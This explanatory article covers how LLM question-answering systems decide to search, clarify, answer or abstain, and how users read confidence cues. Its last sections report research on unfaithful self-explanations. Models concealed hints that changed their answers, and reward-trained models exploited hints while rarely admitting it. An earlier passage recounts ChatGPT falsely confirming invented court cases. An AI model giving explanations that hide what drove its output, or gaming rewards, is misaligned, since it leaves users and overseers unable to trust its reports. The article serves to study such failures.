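# Transparency of language-model question answering: showing users why a system searched, asked, answered or declined

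## What does a question-answering system decide before it replies?

A question-answering system answers questions in everyday language. The ones most people use today, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a great deal of text how text tends to continue. Before replying, the system chooses whether to answer from what the model learned in training, search for documents, ask the user a question, or decline to answer. This choice is usually called a decision, although it need not involve anything like deliberation.

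Users see a system's reply but seldom see why it responded that way. The reason matters because a date that a model produced from memory needs more checking than one copied from a government page. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes transparency research as the study of what a system should disclose so that people can form an appropriate understanding of it. A cue is anything a system displays with an answer, or in place of one, to tell the user about its state or the basis for its response, such as a confidence label, a link or a "searched the web" notice. An explanation is text that gives reasons for an answer or a decision, whether or not those reasons affected the outcome.

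The problem is older than the current products. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that let people search through conversation, treats choosing the system's next utterance as a core part of the design. It identifies deciding when the system should take the initiative as a particular difficulty. The survey also adopts an earlier proposal that a conversational system should have "system revealment", the ability to tell users what it can do and which documents it can draw on.

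### Answering from parameters and answering from documents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. This procedure does not look up facts. The model produces a birth date because training made that continuation likely, whether the date is correct or not, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

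A language model samples each reply from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different replies. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples ten replies to a question and gives them all back to the model as a representation of its own uncertainty. One of the paper's questions asks for the female singer on "Gimme Shelter". Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang on tour, so two names among the ten replies could both be correct. They could also be guesses by a model that lacks the fact. The method improved accuracy in all six models tested, but distinguishing ambiguous questions from missing knowledge remained difficult.

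The knowledge stored in a model's parameters also goes out of date. In October 2024 Google asked its Gemini model "Who won the Super Bowl this year?" with and without search. Without search, the model named the Kansas City Chiefs but cited the 2023 game. With search, it named the Chiefs again and gave the correct game and score. Because the Chiefs had won in both years, a reader who cared only about the team would not have noticed that the first answer was out of date.

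Retrieval fetches documents that supply information missing from the model's parameters. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the developer lists the available tools in the model's instructions. To use a tool, the model writes code in a fixed format, for example the name of a search tool and a query. Surrounding software intercepts that code, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its reply, including any account of what the search found, as a continuation of all this text.

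### The four decisions

Suppose a tenant asks, "When does the new rent cap take effect?" Rent caps differ from place to place and the tenant has not named one, so the system has a reason to ask a clarifying question, which establishes what the user meant before the system answers. It also has a reason to search, because the law may have passed after the model's training ended. If the search finds two official pages with different dates, and nothing shows which is current, the system has a reason to abstain, which means declining because the evidence is insufficient. Abstaining differs from a policy refusal, in which a system declines because a rule forbids the content. A direct answer from memory would be sound only if the conversation had already established the place and the law was old enough for the model to have learned it.

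All of these reasons can hold for one question, and a system may act on several in turn, searching first and asking or abstaining afterwards. It may also remove the need to ask by filling in a missing detail itself. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can estimate a user's general location from their internet address and can draw on saved memories when it rewrites a question into a search query. A request for restaurants "near me" might become a query about restaurants in San Francisco. If a system handled the rent-cap question this way, it would give the tenant a date without asking about the city. That would save most tenants a step, but someone asking on behalf of a parent in another state would get the correct date for a law that doesn't apply to the parent.

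Research schemes tend to leave out one of the four actions. The multiple-choice test by Ross and colleagues offers all four as options (direct answer, tool call, follow-up question, "unable to answer"), but every question requires a tool, so the direct answer is always wrong. Baan and colleagues let their models answer, clarify or abstain, and leave retrieval to future work. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the same three actions and instructs the model not to assume access to search.

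The right decision also depends on what the model knows. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) treats a tool call as an assessment of the model's own limits. A model needs no lookup for the capital of France but always needs one for an invented entity that appears in no training data. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* applies this idea to ambiguity by telling the model to clarify only when two readings of the question lead to different answers that it can reliably give. Otherwise the model is told to answer, even if other readings remain possible. Under that instruction, a model that had learned only one city's rent cap would answer for that city, and the tenant would have no way of knowing that the question had been ambiguous.

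### One formal version of the choice

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) states a rule for three of the decisions. The motivating example is a legal assistant asked, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right clause and replies that employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service. The user has worked for fourteen months. The document is correct and the reply matches it, but the system never established the user's length of service, the one fact that determined the answer.

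The rule begins by sorting information into what the question and the retrieved documents already supply and what an answer would still need. It measures incompleteness as a fraction:

I = missing items / (known items + missing items)

The system answers when I is close to zero. When something is missing, it asks if the user could plausibly supply it and abstains if no reply from the user could. In the tenant's question, one item is known (a rent cap) and one is missing (the place), so I is 1/2. The system asks because the tenant knows where the flat is. Once the tenant has named the city, I falls to zero if the documents give a date, and the system answers. If the documents give no date, the system abstains because asking again would be pointless.

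Sorting cases by who can supply the missing information improves on the common alternative, abstaining when a single confidence score falls below a threshold, because a low score does not show whether asking the user a question would help. But the rule does not cover the decision to search, since PassiveQA retrieves from a fixed collection before it decides anything. A fuller rule would depend on whether the user, further documents or nobody could supply the missing information, and on how the likely gain from searching compares with the effort.

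The code also departs from the rule. One version of the system applies a series of numerical checks, and the first sends the question to Ask whenever the retrieved passages "conflict". By the rule's own standard, this is the wrong outcome for the tenant with two contradictory official pages, since the tenant cannot say which page is current. The check might not even detect this conflict. It measures conflict as the average dissimilarity between numerical representations of the passages, and two pages that differ only in a date would probably look almost identical. If the system displayed "our sources disagree" whenever this check fired, the notice would often be wrong, because the passages would only be covering different topics.

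Baidya then trained a model to make the choice itself. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 71.2 for Answer, 63.4 for Abstain and 32.6 for Ask. The model, Mistral-7B, was small and the training run was short, so these scores are weak evidence of what a leading system could do. The architecture is more interesting here than the scores because it makes the choice a distinct, recorded step. One component writes a labelled decision, and then a separate component for the chosen action writes the reply.

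Many products have no separate moment of decision before the reply. In an example from Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, the model is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born and first writes "I'll search for when Claude Shannon was born." The documentation labels this line as Claude's decision to search, but the model generated it in the same way as the rest of its reply, and the search starts only with the tool call that follows. When a model answers directly, it usually doesn't write even a sentence like this. Direct answers are also by far the most common case. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, rarely asked clarifying questions and almost never refused.

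### The event, the rule and the cause

A system could tell the tenant three kinds of things about a search, and they differ in how someone could verify them.

It could report the event: a search ran with this query and returned these pages. Software can log this exactly. In the Shannon example, Anthropic returns the query ("claude shannon birth date"), the results and a count of one search. The developer decides whether the user sees this record, and can omit some search records from the response when the model ran its searches from inside code.

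A system could report the rule it used to decide whether to search, if it used one. Google's late-2024 documentation described such a rule for Gemini, which scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much it would benefit from fresh information and searched if the score reached a threshold, 0.3 by default. "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?" scored 0.97, and a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13. A request for a toy for a two-year-old scored 0.36, enough to trigger a search by default, although Google commented that the answer didn't need one. "Searched because the score of 0.36 exceeded the threshold of 0.3" is a true and complete account of the last step, but it doesn't explain why the toy request scored 0.36.

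According to Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search*, a page from May 2025, only the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models supported the threshold rule for searching. In Google's current documentation, the model determines whether a search could improve the answer, and the response includes the queries, the citations and a short summary of the model's "thought", but no score or threshold. Anthropic's general guidance says that Claude searches for current prices and recent events and answers directly on established facts. This guidance describes a tendency, and the only firm rule is a cap that developers can place on the number of searches. When the cap stops a search, the system returns an error code that identifies the cap, so the exact reason is available in that case.

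A system could also report the cause of its decision, meaning whatever inside the model led it to write a search call instead of an answer. Logs don't contain this, so researchers have to infer it by experiment. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of two small open models, the numbers passing through the network, just before each model began its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. A simple classifier could predict from these activations, with high accuracy, whether the model would call a tool. To test whether this predictive signal affected the decision, the researchers added or subtracted it while the model ran. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, while an unrelated signal of similar size reversed none.

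In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without the added signal, the model replied that it could not play music. When the experimenters added the signal, the model produced a reasoning trace concluding that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. The experimenters had caused the change in the decision, but the trace gave a different reason for it. The wide range of reversal rates suggests that the signal only partly determines the decision. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial products do not have.

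### Whether a cue is true and whether it helps

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. It can be one without the other. "I searched because rent laws change often" is plausible, but it is faithful only if something corresponding to that consideration produced the search call. A printout of activations might be faithful but wouldn't convince a reader. Liao and Vaughan point out that language models learn to produce plausible text, and that they also do this when explaining themselves.

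A confidence display is accurate if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Of a hundred answers marked 80%, for example, about eighty should be correct. Calibration is a property of the whole set of answers, so a system that is right 70% of the time and prints "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the label does not help the tenant decide whether this particular date is one of the correct ones.

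The tenant needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. One measure of this is the acceptance gap, the share of correct answers that users accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. In an invented example, users judge 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, first without a cue and then with a reassuring explanation attached to each.

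| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 42 (60%) | 56 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
| Acceptance gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct verdicts by users (of 100) | 60 | 68 |

The explanation raised acceptance by 20 points for both right and wrong answers, so users became no better at telling them apart. The number of correct verdicts in the bottom row still rises from 60 to 68, because most of the answers were right and users accepted more answers of both kinds. Reporting only that row would make the explanation seem helpful. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would reach 70 correct verdicts, with an acceptance gap of zero.

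## When is a cue interpretable to the person who reads it?

Researchers often define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human can understand, without specifying which human. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sensible AI* that work in this field concentrates on improving the explanation and neglects the person who will use it. In their example, a doctor's diagnostic software lists the symptoms that counted most towards a prediction. The list may be accurate, but it does not show whether the model learned from few patients like this one, which the doctor needs to know, or why a feared disease is unlikely, which the patient may want to know.

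The organisational theorist Karl Weick studied how people make sense of surprising events. He argued that they build their understanding from the few details that stand out to them, and stop looking for an accurate story once they have a plausible one. Kaur and colleagues apply this to machine learning as a set of proposals, not experimental findings. If they are right, a person who sees "85% confident" under an answer will probably settle on the first sensible meaning that comes to mind.

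### A test with four parts

For a cue to be usefully interpretable, the reader must correctly infer what information it carries, and the cue must describe the system accurately. It must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, at least to some extent, and suggest something the reader can do, such as opening a page, adding a missing detail or phoning the housing office.

A cue can meet three of these conditions and fail the other. Suppose the tenant who asked about the rent cap gets a date, the notice "searched the web" and links to three pages. The notice is true, answers given after a search may well be right more often, and the tenant can open the pages. But a tenant who thinks the notice means the system confirmed the date has misread it, because it means only that a search ran.

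Suppose a developer displays "checked against official sources" whenever ten sampled replies give the same date. The notice is false, because the software didn't check any sources, but readers would understand it. They could also act on it by spending less time checking the answer. The notice might even be a fairly good sign that the date is right, if the model's samples tend to agree when they are correct.

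A warning under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important facts", is clear, true and practical, but it cannot help readers tell right answers from wrong ones because it appears with all of them. A well-made "low confidence" label can help with this, but the tenant may still not know what to do if nothing shows whether the doubt concerns the city, the law or the date.

### What readers take "confidence" to mean

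Confidence displays are a good way to try out the test, because they look simple and several research groups have now shown them to users. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran three studies in the United States. They first interviewed eight regular chatbot users aged 16 to 29 for an hour each, showing them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. The mock-ups showed confidence as a high or low label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), as a label with a drop-down, or in the wording of the answer.

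All eight participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the text that was right or the degree to which the answer matched its source. One participant took a very confident answer as proof that the system had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several participants moved between these readings during their interview.

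If "85%" under the tenant's answer is the chance of being right, there is a 15% chance that the date is wrong. If it is the share of the text that is right, the date could be wrong even if most of the paragraph is right. If it measures agreement with the source, the answer may accurately repeat a page that is two years old. A tenant who thinks the number means the answer has already been checked will not check it again. If a developer computes one of these quantities but prints only "85% confident", readers have to guess which one it is.

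Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of how the system arrived at it. One said they would want the number to be 100% for a question about their own health, but a system that reports its confidence accurately could rarely show that. Participants repeatedly asked for sources alongside the score, and several treated low confidence mainly as a prompt to look at the evidence. One said it would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself".

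Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Nearly all (94.7%) said they checked answers some of the time, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. They mostly checked by searching online or by reading the sources the chatbot supplied or what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions such as recipes. People seem to want cues about uncertainty, although they have little practice using them.

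### How far a label moves people

The third study was an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the usual dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily, five times the right one.

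Participants saw one of six things under the answer: no indicator, a high or low confidence label, a percentage, the same high or low rating in a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. They rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. The next screen showed whether the answer was correct, and they rated their trust again.

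Before the reveal, participants gave answers marked with high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62. Average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The researchers had put both high and low confidence marks on right and wrong answers alike, so the marks carried no information about correctness. They still affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The analysis found no significant difference in the marks' effect between right and wrong answers, so participants had no better way to tell them apart.

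This result shows that people give a confidence label some weight without any evidence that it is accurate. Whether this helps them depends on how good the system's estimates are. The result does not show that confidence labels are useless, since the labels in this study were uninformative by design.

The format of the indicator had very little effect on ratings. Warren and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.002 to 0.004 for indicator type, which means it explained roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in ratings after the analysis set other factors aside. Trust was highest with the plain label and lowest with the percentage, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Ratings of accuracy, trust and overall impression often did not differ from those of people who had seen no indicator.

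After the reveal, these small differences between indicators disappeared. Correctness now explained 0.485 of the variation in trust, and participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones by 1.9 standard deviations. This is probably because a confidence label substitutes for knowing whether an answer is right, and participants now knew. The final question also began by reminding them whether the response was correct. A real tenant usually gives notice or withholds rent before learning whether the date was right, so the ratings from before the reveal are closer to ordinary use.

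Trust did still differ by confidence level in one way. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among people who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues infer that users punish confident errors, and suggest that displays should lean towards caution. The interviews support this inference, with one participant saying that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. But people who had seen high confidence also tended to start with higher trust, which may explain some of the difference because their trust had further to fall.

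Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others regardless of the indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also work less well on medical questions, although they found no significant interaction between confidence and topic in their analysis of perceived accuracy. The larger weakness of the experiment is that it measures first impressions rather than reliance, because participants judged a single still image, could not open a source and made no decision based on the answer.

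### Readers seldom notice a false cue

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that people believe only accurate cues, so a false cue could do harm. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, recruited 160 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read ten three-sentence answers to questions such as how the United States had reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. Some groups saw good answers, and others saw answers in which the researchers had planted errors, bias or gaps.

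Most groups also saw three cues: an expandable source passage with the relevant parts highlighted, a confidence score and, where the design called for one, a note on the answer's limitations. For half of these groups, the researchers degraded the cues. They replaced the source with the opening passage of a Wikipedia article on the general topic, which did not support the answer. They reversed the confidence score, so that a good answer had a low score. They replaced the limitation note with an irrelevant one, such as a warning about outdated sources when the real difficulty was that the question was controversial. They meant the irrelevant notes to be easy to spot.

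People rated the system's communication of confidence lower when the confidence scores were reversed, but they did not rate the irrelevant limitation notes reliably lower than the accurate ones. Nobody mentioned the mismatched sources in their written comments, and some people praised the spoiled cues for encouraging them to think critically. The lack of comments is only weak evidence that people didn't notice the mismatch, but their ratings of how well the answers were supported also showed no reliable difference between good and bad sources. These were the more careful participants, since the researchers had already discarded 113 of 273 submissions for failed attention checks.

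A reader may catch a reversed score more easily than a mismatched source, because they can compare the score with their own impression of the answer. Seeing that a source exists does not show whether it supports the answer, so to catch a mismatch the reader has to open the passage and compare it with the answer sentence by sentence.

Łajewska and colleagues also found that people rated answers without any cues as the most useful, whether the answers were good or flawed. They suggest that the cues may have taken more effort than they were worth, or may have made people more critical. If the cues made people more critical, lower ratings are partly a success, because flawed answers should seem less useful. Usefulness ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and with only 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed modest effects. Presenting the cues as text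 or as graphics made no clear difference to usefulness ratings, although one participant disliked the signal-bar display of confidence, calling it a "wifi connection symbol", and asked for percentages instead.

### Why a calibrated 80% does not find the errors

Suppose a system's confidence is perfectly calibrated and every reader understands it as the chance that an answer is right. If the system marks 100 answers "80%", readers still cannot use the mark to tell which 20 are wrong, because all 100 have the same one.

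A reader who follows the number by accepting 80 answers and rejecting 20, without knowing which to reject, does worse than one who accepts everything. On average, this reader accepts 64 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct judgements instead of 80. The acceptance gap is zero in both cases. A reader who checked ten answers at random would find about two errors and miss the other 18.

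More decimal places would not help. The system would have to give different numbers to different answers. Say it can sort the same 100 into two groups of 50 and mark one group 98% and the other 62%:

| Mark | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 62% | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The system is no more accurate than before, and its confidence was calibrated in both cases. But a reader can now find 19 of the 20 errors by checking only the answers marked 62%, which are half of the total. Rejecting all 50 would be a poor use of the label, because it would discard 31 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones. The reader still has the original difficulty within that group, because the label doesn't show which 19 are wrong.

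A calibrated number can still help a reader decide what to do. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss from acting on it, exceeds the effort of checking. If acting on a wrong date would waste an hour of the tenant's time and a check takes two minutes, an answer marked 80% carries an expected loss of 12 minutes and is worth checking. At 98%, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, and the tenant can reasonably skip the check. Someone facing eviction has far more than an hour at stake and should check both answers. Readers can only reason this way if they understand the number as the chance that the answer is right, rather than, say, the share of the text that came from a source.

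### Saying "I'm not sure"

A system can also put its doubt into words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people who answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. For one group, the answers expressed no doubt. For another, some answers opened in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), and for a third, some opened impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

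People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right than people who saw no hedges. In a follow-up analysis, the gain came from participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had weaker effects in the same direction, and they were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two wordings differ in effect, but they do invite different inferences, since "I'm not sure" places the doubt in the system, while "it's not clear" could suggest to the tenant that the law itself is unsettled.

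The hedges improved participants' accuracy even though the researchers assigned them to answers at random, so the wording could not reveal which answers were wrong. A plausible explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check the links in the answers or other sources, which can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. As reports on the system, the hedges were false, since nothing about its state determined where they appeared. In deployed products the model writes its own hedges, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found those poorly calibrated too.

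Small changes of wording can make a large difference to how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer according to the phrase that introduced it:

| Introductory phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
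| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages in the list are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so a small gap like that between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between 4% and 88% is not. Phrases near the bottom of this scale suit only answers that are almost always wrong. If half of a system's hedged answers were right and people relied on 4% of them, whether right or wrong, they would pass over 48 of every 50 right answers. Plain phrasing also affects reliance. About two-thirds of people relied on "I would answer it's", although it gives no level of confidence.

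### Marking the doubtful part

A single number or hedge for a whole reply hides that some of its claims may be more reliable than others. The rent-cap answer, for example, might give the right law but the wrong date. A finer display could mark each step of the reasoning, or each word, separately.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested these options on 192 people, most of them graduates. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers, half of them wrong, from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty figure that the model had given for its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own figure. The fourth saw the text with doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web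 before deciding.

The acceptance gaps below follow from the rates that the researchers report.

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

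Shading individual words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by nearly 6 points, so it did not help people tell them apart. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was smallest when people saw a single figure for the whole answer, but this may be noise, because the effect of correctness on agreement did not differ significantly between groups. The share of questions that people got right did not differ reliably either, ranging from 62% to 66% across groups.

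People checked less when they saw the argument diagram. With no uncertainty displayed, they opened a link for about 56% of questions and searched the web for 34%. With the diagram, these figures fell to 32% and 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a kind of checking. It contained only the model's arguments and the model's own ratings of them, with no outside evidence, so this would be the same mistake as reading confidence as proof of verification.

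A more basic problem is that word shading shows the model's doubt about which word to write, whether or not the choice changes the meaning. The researchers calculated the uncertainty of a word as 1 − p, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of that word. If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, p is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. A model that is evenly split between "begins" and "starts" gives each a probability of about 0.5, and so does a model that is evenly split between "January" and "July". The display would shade both choices equally, though only the month matters to the tenant.

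The study does not isolate the effect of fineness, because the three displays also differed in appearance and in how they estimated uncertainty. The researchers left the estimates uncalibrated to imitate current systems. Some participants said that the stated certainty did not match the quality of the answer, and one did not understand how the system had determined it. Better estimates might have produced better results, but highlighting may still have a drawback. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), which Warren and colleagues cite, marking the uncertain parts of an answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

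A participant in a study by Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the remaining complaint: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The researchers built *U-Lens* to answer this question. It finds the doubtful parts of a long reply, which may be a word, a sentence, a passage or a relation between two statements, and lists them with the most doubtful first. For most of these, it scores doubt as one minus the estimated probability that the facts support the text. The estimate comes from a statistical model that the researchers trained on labelled pieces of text from 120 replies and tested on 30 others. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and recommends a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question.

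Mei and colleagues compared U-Lens with plain labels of low, medium or high on each sentence. Eighteen people used both, on different texts, to prepare background notes for a teammate, and could check only five items in each text. With the sentence labels, they used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that turned out to be correct, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort. Their verdicts on the items they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference too small to be reliable in a group of this size.

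Both displays estimated doubt in the same way, so the advantage probably came from what U-Lens did with the estimates. The experiment cannot show whether the ranking, the smaller targets, the reasons or the suggested steps produced the advantage. People followed the main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not simply obey the suggestions. Several said the advice was most useful for working out what to ask or look for.

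The test conditions favoured a system of this kind. The researchers chose texts with a moderate number of mistakes, and because checks were limited to five, finding some of the errors was enough to do well. In a mostly correct reply, a ranked list of doubts could lead people to look for errors that do not exist.

Participants worried about the text that U-Lens left unmarked. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time searching the unmarked parts for anything the system might have missed. A missing mark in U-Lens means only that the system found no doubt large enough to list, but readers can easily take it to mean that the sentence is correct.

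## Does a model's account of its answer describe how the answer arose?

A reader who doubts an answer can ask the system to explain it. The tenant might type "Why July?" and receive a paragraph about when the law passed and how long such laws usually take to come into force. The model generates that paragraph as it generated the date, by predicting one token after another. Its input includes the date and the request for reasons, but nothing in the process requires it to use a record of how it arrived at July.

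Suppose the model gave "January" and "July" equal probability and the software happened to pick July. If the user asks why, the model will probably give reasons for July, because a justification of the date already in the conversation is a likely continuation. If the software had picked January, the model would probably have given reasons for January, and neither answer would include the true explanation, that the software picked at random between two equally likely options.

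### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of its own answer only looks like an explanation. In the usual technical sense, an explanation of a program's output refers to something that helped produce it, such as the training data, parameters or activations. A model asked for its reasons runs again and writes new text. Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it is outside the output it is meant to explain. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view the reasons still have no connection to the mechanism that produced it.

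Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. This reply sounded like verification but was another prediction from the same model.

The central step in Sarkar's argument is that an explanation cannot reflect information about how the model produced an answer if that information is not accessible when the model writes the explanation. This is correct, but the condition may not hold. Current language models are transformers, whose attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When the model writes its reasons, these layers can draw on activations computed at the earlier positions, including some that led to "July". Part of the relevant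 information is therefore accessible, but only experiments can show whether models use it.

The argument that a model's stated reasons have no connection to its output is also weaker when the model writes the reasons before the answer. The reasoning trace then becomes part of the input from which the model predicts its answer, so the words in the trace can affect the answer. They may not be the main cause, and the trace may leave out other causes.

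### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's account with its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 1, 3 and 5 to get 9.

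The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model. One approximated the sum and the other worked out its last digit. For example, if the first path narrows the total to the nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits both. Neither path works by carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Its account therefore describes a correct way to add, but not the one it used. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls an explanation truthful if it agrees with outside facts, and treats faithfulness as a separate property. Someone who checked the schoolbook steps would find no mistake, and so would have no reason to suspect that the model had added the numbers differently.

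To find the two paths, the researchers built a second network that approximates the original model but is easier to read. It contains about 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers traced which features influenced an answer, then altered the matching activity in the original model to see whether the answer changed. For example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

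Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that this method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The addition case therefore shows that a model's account can differ from its computation, but not how often it does.

In other examples from the same research, the model's written steps only sometimes matched its internal ones. They matched on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where the internal steps included finding the square root of 64. Asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to write intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is weaker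 evidence of a mismatch than the backward steps, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so a calculation may have gone undetected.

### Changing the question to test the explanation

A simpler test needs no access to a model's internals. For example, a tester asks when the rent cap takes effect, and the system answers January. The tester then repeats the question with a hint added: "My landlord thinks it starts in July." If the answer changes to July, the hint probably caused the change. If the explanation discusses the text of the law and never mentions the landlord, it has left out something that changed the answer. Researchers repeat this over many questions and, among the answers that changed to match the hint, count how many explanations acknowledge it.

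The test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing it doesn't prove the explanation faithful, since an explanation might mention the landlord and misdescribe everything else. The same approach works for citations and stated reasons for declining to answer, which can also name something that had no influence.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. Models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option on new questions. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for that choice, with no mention of the option's position.

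*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. The researchers planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where one had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer, so length is not a guide to reliability. Some models had learned to exploit hints because training rewarded the resulting answers, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

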